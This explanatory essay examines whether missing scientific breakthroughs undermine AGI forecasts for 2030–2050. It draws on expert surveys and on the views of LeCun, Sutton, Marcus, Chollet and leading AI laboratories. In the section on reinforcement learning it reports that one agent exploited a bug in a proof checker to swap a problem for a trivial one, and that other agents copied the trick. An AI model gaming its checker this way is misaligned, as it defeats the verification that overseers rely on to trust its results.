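# Missing scientific breakthroughs and the AI capabilities forecast for 2030–2050

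## What has been forecast, and what counts as a missing breakthrough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have been polling one another about when it will arrive since at least 2009, and the most frequently quoted dates fall between 2030 and 2050. One objection to those dates is that AGI depends on scientific discoveries nobody has made, and nobody can predict when they will be made. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the forecasters were predicting, which is less clear than the quoted dates suggest.

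### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports the largest poll, conducted in October 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The central question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

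*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a mid-century date from a poll in 2012 and 2013, with a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, rising to 90% by 2075. In the larger survey, the year by which the forecast gave a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

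Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 figure from three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, so the group's probability for year *t* is F(*t*) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(*t*), where Fᵢ is the curve for person *i* and N is the number of people. F reaches one half in 2047, which need not match many respondents' own even-odds dates. The answers also depended heavily on phrasing. The even-odds date for HLMI was 34 years away for the half of respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years away for the half who were given probabilities and asked for years. About 15% of the people contacted took part, though the team's checks found no sign of a large participation bias.

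### Two questions, 69 years apart

Respondents to the same survey also forecast when labour would be fully automated, defined as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The question again concerned feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

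Respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, which is very odd. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this, because the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they point to differences in how the questions were asked. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will plausibly give a later date than someone who reads the abstract phrase "every task". Only the HLMI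 question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), offers a simpler explanation, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation fails if respondents disregarded adoption, as the question required, but some may have considered it anyway.

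Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that in the raw answers the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent to the question about full automation gave it a 10% chance within 50. Opinion on full automation by 2080 or 2100 split into one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so an average date of around 2116 matches neither group's view. Adamczewski's own combination of the two questions, which also aggregates the answers differently, yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date. The claim that "experts expect it by 2047" therefore leaves out the later of the two results, which is a reason to doubt the date's precision even if no discovery is missing.

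### The dates as of 2026

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

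The most recent expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an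 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

This forecast is conditional. Multiplying it by the probability that the condition is met gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional even-odds date falls between those years. These figures are rough because medians do not combine exactly. Forecasters were also asked what panellists will agree on, which reflects what machines will be able to do only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error involving the framing of a question of this kind. A critic writing as titotal published a full breakdown of the error.

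Forecasts from outside the expert panels tend to give earlier dates. In February 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus uses its own definition, which has four conditions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. That is a narrower target than HLMI, since an AI researcher need not be able to do physical work such as fitting a kitchen. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the spread among forecasts to such differences in definition, but by no means all of it, since people with similar training,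 in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

### How present systems work

The systems in question are mostly large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. Over an enormous amount of text, the network learns grammar and a good deal about the world, because accurate prediction requires both.

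Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise with an automatic checker, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Since September 2024 developers have used this to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so that more computing at the time of use improves the results. An agent is a model inside a software loop. The model issues a command, such as running a program or opening a file, the software returns the outcome, and the model chooses its next step. Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing at the time of use, and the software around agents.

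A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so whatever an agent learns during a job is stored only in its context window or in notes it has saved.

Scaling means improving such systems with more computing, more data and larger models while keeping the method broadly the same. A breakthrough, in the sense relevant to the objection, is a new idea or result that adding money, data or computing to known methods could not have produced.

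### Three kinds of gap

A forecast of general AI can fail for three reasons, and only one of them involves a missing discovery.

- **Science:** nobody knows how to do it. If no known method would let a model keep learning through years of work without losing its old skills, no budget would buy that ability.
- **Engineering:** somebody knows how, but nobody has built it. Today's recipe might suffice in a data centre ten times larger than any now standing, and then the wait is for chips and electricity.
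- **Diffusion:** it exists, and people have not taken it up. AI had produced no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, as Todd notes, although over the previous eighteen months it had outrun most forecasts of its technical progress.

Respondents to both of the 2023 questions were told to ignore adoption, so slow uptake by businesses is not evidence against the 2047 forecast. Engineering is only partly excluded. For the 39 narrower tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year, so a known method that still needs a few months of engineering would qualify. The definitions also differ on cost. A machine that matches a lawyer's work at three times the lawyer's salary could count towards AGI on the LEAP definition but would fail the HLMI test. Cheaper computing might be enough for it to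 pass, without any new discovery.

### The argument in steps

The missing-breakthrough argument concerns the scientific gap alone. It runs as follows, with X standing for whatever ability the critic thinks is absent:

1. The forecast capability requires ability X.
2. Present methods cannot yield X, however far anyone scales them.
3. No one knows how to get X.
4. So the forecast date has no firm basis.

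Each step needs different evidence. Testing premise 1 means asking whether the capability needs each of the main candidates for X, such as learning unfamiliar tasks and remembering them, or acting in the physical world, and whether machines still lack them. Premise 2 depends on how much past progress came from new ideas and how much from more computing. Premise 3 may be true today but become false quite soon if AI systems can find the missing method themselves. The inference to 4 holds only if nobody can put useful odds on when a discovery will happen, which depends partly on how discoveries arrive and partly on the record of past forecasts and promises.

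X has to be the same ability throughout the argument. If X is manual dexterity, premise 1 is true of HLMI, which covers every task, including installing the wiring in a house. But it is false of AGI as the LEAP panel defined it, because that definition excludes physical work. A critic who uses dexterity for premise 1 and, say, scientific originality for premise 2 has not given an argument against either forecast.

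The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a date without a firm basis could be too late as easily as too early. A missing discovery might come sooner than expected.

The forecasters also did not deny that discoveries are needed. They answered the HLMI question on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues", so a researcher who thinks two large ideas are still missing could consistently answer 2047 by guessing how long two large ideas take. The critic has to argue that such guesses are worthless. One cross-check in the survey is more vulnerable to the critic's argument. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, and projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years. This projection assumes that the remaining distance resembles the distance already covered, which contradicts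 premise 2.

### Why "has it arrived?" depends on the definition

Premise 1 needs a fixed meaning for "the forecast capability", but in September 2026 it became obvious that there isn't one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both spoke of AGI as having arrived. A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The society, which represents researchers in the field, noted that neither executive had given a definition or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

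The proposed tests vary widely. To pass Turing's imitation game, a machine must hold a conversation that passes as human. To pass the Lovelace Test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they designed the machine. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Nilsson Employment Test requires it to do the jobs people do for pay. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage recently proposed ten very different tasks and treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

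The direct results that exist for Astra are uneven. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who equates general intelligence with mathematical reasoning could conclude from these scores that the threshold has been passed, while someone who looks for reliable everyday work could conclude that it has not. The answer also depends on what counts as one system. A stronger internal model produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in the same month, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to Astra.

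Some of the dispute comes from treating breadth and level of ability as a single scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the two are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but weak. If breadth is the standard, AGI came several years ago, and every forecast for the 2030s or 2040s was too late. Joscha Bach, who was among the first to work under the AGI label, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. On his view, efficient learning is the X of premise 1.

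HLMI is stricter than most of these definitions in requiring machines to outperform people at every task. Falling short on a single task, such as house wiring, would mean HLMI had not arrived. LEAP's definition of AGI could be met even if a tenth of the useful desk work in every profession remained beyond the system.

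## The view that today's methods lack something essential

Several prominent researchers hold that no amount of scaling will turn present systems into human-level AI, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks these systems need a model of the physical world, Richard Sutton the ability to keep learning, and Gary Marcus explicit symbols. François Chollet long argued that they lacked the ability to pick up new skills quickly. Progress on one of these therefore does not weaken the arguments based on the others.

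### A model of the physical world

LeCun won a Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind much of modern computer vision. He left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and co-founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to large language models.

LeCun's argument starts from how a language model predicts the next word, which is by scoring every entry in a fixed vocabulary. This works because the vocabulary is finite, but video has no such list of candidates. In a July 2026 talk in Paris, covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he gave the example of a camera panning across a room. Nothing in the earlier frames determines what comes into view, so a system trained to predict every pixel produces a blurry average of the possibilities. A bigger network would not help, because the missing information was never in its input.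 LeCun wants systems to predict an abstract summary of the scene instead. In the same talk, also covered by French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said that video generators, which seem to manage without such a summary, do so by inventing plausible details.

Yann LeCun thinks this failure matters because acting sensibly requires prediction. In an April 2026 lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. An agent with such a model can compare several actions before choosing one. He said that almost no current agents can do this.

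LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone, at nearly two megabytes per waking second. The comparison shows that there is plenty of video to learn from, but it is weaker evidence that text is inadequate, because the number of bytes does not measure their usefulness. Video is very repetitive, and children born blind grow up generally intelligent with a small fraction of that input.

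LeCun has not softened his view during 2026. On 30 November, the Chinese portal 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. This claim does not directly cover language models that also learn from images, but LeCun argues that splitting images into tokens, the fragments a language model processes, and mixing them with text loses most of what matters about the physical world.

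LeCun's examples suggest a test of his view, though he has not proposed a formal one. In Seoul in October, he said that no car can drive itself everywhere, although any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) on the Chinese site 凤凰网. A language model that learned to drive that quickly would be strong evidence against his view, but a car that did so with a separate world model would support it, however soon it arrived.

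At the same event he granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. The LEAP forecast leaves out physical work, so to challenge it he would have to show that accountants and lawyers also depend on a model of the physical world. His own timetable is not obviously later than the experts'. He told the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path. That is compatible with a date of 2047 or 2050.

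### Learning that never stops

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and now runs a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He considers a system that stops learning after a training phase to be the oddity.

Sutton's objection rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it as it meets new situations. A larger model gives a better approximation, but one that still stops improving when training ends. The same reasoning explains why they call synthetic data, which models or simulators generate for use in training, "a big mistake". Sutton puts language models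 at about a quarter of intelligence.

LeCun's systems can learn a great deal by watching recorded video, whereas Sutton wants agents to learn from the consequences of their own actions. The main obstacle to lifelong learning in neural networks is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material wipes out old skills. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with ideas he already has. If he is right, current methods do lack something essential, but the missing-breakthrough argument is wrong that no one knows how to supply it.

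If a model with fixed weights stayed good at a job for several years while the job changed, that would be strong evidence against Sutton's hypothesis. Such a model could still keep notes, as agents do now. Whether it could stay good at the job therefore depends largely on whether reading its notes can replace updating its weights, and Sutton's hypothesis alone does not settle that.

### Explicit symbols

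Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, wants machines to work with explicit symbols, as algebra and logic do. The rule x + 0 = x holds for every number, but a neural network that has only seen examples may follow it near those examples and break it further away. More training data widens the range where the network follows the rule but does not make it unlimited, so on this account a scaled-up model will keep making strange mistakes in unfamiliar cases. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbols and rules. This conflicts with Sutton's warning in *The Bitter Lesson* against building human ideas about thinking into machines.

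Marcus has said more precisely than the others what would count against his view. On 30 December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight of the ten tasks the two men treat as a test of generality. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000.

Ordinary adults could do four of the tasks: following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The remaining four would be difficult even for the best people in their fields: writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay,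 making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

Marcus, one of the two parties, wrote on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A panel of judges will make the final decision. Some of the tasks look closer to being achieved than his remark suggests. Astra formalised the proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that month, although the amended proof task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The solution itself might count as a Nobel-level discovery if the judges accept a theorem as science. The judges may also credit a task that no developer has attempted, provided it was feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's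 work.

Even if Marcus lost his bet, that would refute only part of his position, as his reaction to Astra illustrates. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that Astra kept compact symbolic notes while it worked through unfamiliar game-like environments. In one, it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, and matched each operation to a control. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic world models, which he had campaigned for over nearly a decade.

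One reply is that the notes emerged from scaled training. If a neural network learned to write them without anyone building in the symbols, Marcus was right that such problems require symbols but wrong to think that present methods would not produce them. This may well be correct, but checking it requires details of how Astra works, and Marcus complained that little was known about that. Whether the ability was learned or built in, it now exists in some form, so it is unlikely to be the discovery that AGI still requires.

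Marcus's remaining doubt is about robustness, which he calls the key question. He expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. That worry is reasonable, but it differs from the claim that symbols are absent.

Astra's notes are also evidence against LeCun's remark in April about agents and their actions. The notes record what each control does to a game, which makes them a world model by his own definition, though that world is small, digital and free of the noise that concerns him.

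### Learning new skills quickly

Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. By that definition, a high score on a familiar task proves little, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data. On this view, scaling fails because it adds skills without making the next one easier to learn, and new tasks keep arising for which nobody has collected data.

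This position is unusually easy to test because Chollet designed puzzles that a system cannot prepare for by memorising. According to ARC Prize, Astra has beaten human performance on 96% of the levels in the third version, and Chollet has revised his forecast.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, makes a similar case with an older example. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after training on a large set of recorded human games and playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Bouchard assumes a human professional needs 23 years of practice, a generous estimate, and people still learn over 2,500 times faster. Human players also adapt when an opponent changes tactics, whereas AlphaStar stopped learning once its training ended. But AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, while people start the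 game knowing what a map, an army and a bluff are. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a system with broad pretraining could learn the same game.

### How many researchers agree

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described this as a question about large language models, but the wording covers every current approach.

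Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research environment, and 53% were in North America. They chose whether to take part and which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, although press reports treated it as a share of all 475.

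The survey's age is a bigger problem. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published in March 2025, so respondents knew GPT-4, its close successors and at most the earliest reasoning models. According to Live Science, some cited the fact that GPT-5 had not appeared as a sign of stagnation, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. Henry Kautz, a member of the panel, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that even AI researchers underestimated the best systems and that their perception lagged the technology by a year or two.

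The result is also compatible with the forecasts it appears to undermine, because the question mentions no date. Someone who expects new ideas to bring AGI by 2040 would give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI will never arrive.

Fortune (2025) presented the 76% as apparent support for LeCun, but other answers in the survey fit Marcus better. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. In its chapter on embodied AI, the panel contradicted part of LeCun's programme by arguing that passively watching video does not teach an agent how to act. It also found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level embodied agents and suggested that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

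Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that present systems are all large feedforward circuits, in which information flows from input to output without looping back. He argues that such circuits represent many concepts badly, so they must be enormous and need vast amounts of data, and they still leave gaps. That would explain why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and read them back in, so they are not confined to a single pass through the circuit.

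### Whether a list of weaknesses shows that an idea is missing

Bouchard combines most of these complaints into a list of six unsolved problems. The first is hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task such as making a sandwich into smaller ones, down to stepping over the cat on the way to the bread. The others are continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization (coping with situations unlike the training data) and reliability. In November 2025 Bouchard claimed that language models had made no progress on any of them.

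That claim was too strong even then, since Bouchard also accepted that data efficiency had improved over the previous decade, though not fast enough. The part about generalization is now out of date. Bouchard's main evidence was that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field, and that scaling training data and compute by another factor of a million might not change this. Less than a year later, an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Bouchard prefers to measure progress by basic research and practical use rather than benchmarks, but the objection to benchmarks doesn't apply to an original proof.

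Even if all six weaknesses remained, they would not show that a new idea is needed, since some or all of them could be gaps in engineering. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) takes "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". By that standard, combining two existing techniques or adding a memory to an agent could count as a current method, even though neither is just scaling. The AAAI question did not distinguish a need for new ideas from a need for more engineering.

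A critic can close the gap by explaining why known methods must fail, or by showing that a weakness stays the same as computing power grows. The best explanation of the six is the one for continual learning. A model with fixed weights still has fixed weights when it is a hundred times larger, so scaling alone cannot make it learn on the job, although regular retraining might be good enough for many jobs. For learning from video, LeCun's argument about unpredictable pixels is persuasive against one way of training but applies much less to others.

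The argument about reliability is different because it concerns resources. Bouchard argues that each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% accuracy takes exponentially more data. Bouchard's point about electricity also concerns resources. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. If that is right, such scaling is not feasible at present, but cheaper computing or more efficient training could make it feasible without a discovery about intelligence.

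The list does not support a confident date either. Bouchard writes that we have no idea when the video problem will be solved, yet puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000. Suppose each of the six problems takes 11 years on average, with the same chance of a solution every year. If researchers have to solve them one after another, the chance of finishing all six between November 2025 and the end of 2034 is about 1 in 5,000. If they can work on all six at once, it is about 3%, which is 150 times higher. AMI Labs and Oak Lab are already working on two of them in parallel.

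## The views that the forecasts can still be met

Two groups of researchers think AI can still meet the forecasts. One group denies premise 2 of the missing-breakthrough argument because it expects known methods to keep improving as developers add computing power and data. The other group accepts premise 2 but expects researchers to find the necessary new ideas in time.

### Extrapolating the trend

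Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a short version of the scaling argument in November 2024. He said that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", it looks as though AI will get there by 2026 or 2027. The blog post _AGI, ASI, A*I_ sets this remark beside several less confident ones. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. John Schulman, another co-founder, said that "it's hard to know what we need".

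Amodei argues that AI systems should at some point overtake people, because larger systems have done better at almost everything researchers measured and developers can keep enlarging them. This argument requires no theory of intelligence. Supporters can also point to supposed limits that later systems overcame. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 got this example right the following year.

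But a trend covers only what people measure. A model that cannot learn on the job may still score higher every year on tests that don't measure that ability. People also can't predict a date from a rising trend unless they know what level it has to reach.

### Why more inputs might keep working

The four drivers that Todd described for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours are a reason to expect the trend to continue, because each uses an existing method to turn extra computing into better results. Prediction errors in pretraining fall fairly predictably as networks and datasets grow. In reinforcement learning, a model's correct solutions can help train a successor that solves harder problems. A model in use can try a problem many times and pick the most common answer. Agents improve as the models inside them become more reliable.

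Small gains in reliability can produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job. It will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. The agent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding without any new discovery about planning. Bouchard's objection that each extra nine of reliability takes far more data still applies, although agents that notice and correct their own mistakes can succeed with lower per-step reliability.

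The reinforcement learning loop also reduces the dependence on human text, which may run short before 2030, but it needs a reliable checker. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Much professional work has no automatic checker, so it is unclear how far reinforcement learning can drive progress beyond mathematics and programming.

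Falling costs support the case for scaling, and critics rarely address them. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI could therefore meet HLMI's price condition even if the best models stopped improving.

80,000 Hours accepts that spending on computing and the number of AI researchers cannot keep rising at recent rates much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by around then or progress probably slows a lot. The scaling argument therefore supports a date near 2030 quite well, but it is harder to use it to defend the later survey dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 without any new ideas has to explain why the systems of the early 2030s will fall short and why 15 years of slower growth will then be enough.

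### *The Bitter Lesson*

The best-known source for the scaling argument is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use much more computing later overtook those programs. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so Sutton argued that search and learning, the two methods that can make use of it, win in the long run.

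Supporters of scaling conclude that AGI needs a general method and bigger computers, and that nobody has to understand how the mind works first. Genewein and colleagues accept part of this, but point out that brute-force search fails on virtually every realistic problem, including chess, even with more computing power. Strong chess programs examine a tiny fraction of the possible games because they have good ways of judging which moves to consider, and it took ideas to find those ways. Sutton's history is therefore good evidence about which ideas last, but it does not show that ideas have become unnecessary.

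Sutton rejects the use of his essay to defend language models. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they learn from text that people wrote, so he regards them partly as another way of putting human knowledge into a machine. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, much as search overtook hand-coded chess knowledge.

The scaling view has firmer support from mathematics. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both co-authors of the DeepMind paper, earlier defined the intelligence of an agent π as

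Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates their probabilities as it observes more, and picks the actions with the best expected outcome. No computer can run AIXI, but there are programs that approximate it more closely the more computing they get.

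Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a huge network to predict text is a practical approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which developers would add planning. If so, today's methods might pass human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, provided they absorb current work on continual learning and world models. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Brute-force approximations of AIXI also need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily. Although the theory gives some reason to think that enough computing power would suffice, it gives no reason to think anyone could afford that much by 2050.

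People also disagree about what counts as a known method. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ notes that reasoning models and tool use became major advances after GPT-4, so anyone who declared in 2023 that AI needed nothing else would have been wrong. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but researchers still had to work out how to use it to teach a language model to reason. If that was a breakthrough, the scaling view failed in 2024 and needed a discovery to recover. But if it was only a new use for an old method, researchers might develop some of the abilities that critics call missing in the same way.

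### The claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a spring 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they will reach AGI. OpenAI had just given up video generation. According to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, the company sees video-based world models such as Sora as "a different branch of the tech tree". OpenAI is therefore betting research money against LeCun's programme.

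When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

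Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that would settle the matter. Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation that runs those puzzles said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian computing society, that the puzzles measure only one part of human intelligence. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he did not mention this definition in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business, "it's a hypothetical".

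Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, since the same post promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). But LeCun and Sutton also run companies whose prospects depend on language models not being enough, so financial incentive is a poor guide to who is right. The consultancy Forrester makes a fairer complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He helped develop a definition of AGI and then turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

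Astra's abilities are better evidence than either announcement. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors in the company's largest run so far, which suggests that scaling still improves models. For the first time, OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, so scale may not fully explain Astra's abilities.

### Expecting the missing ideas in time

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, disagrees with Brockman's view that language models alone will be enough to reach AGI. He has said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". About half of his company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and he bets that AGI will need both. He still wrote in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He defined AGI as a system with all the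 cognitive capabilities of the brain.

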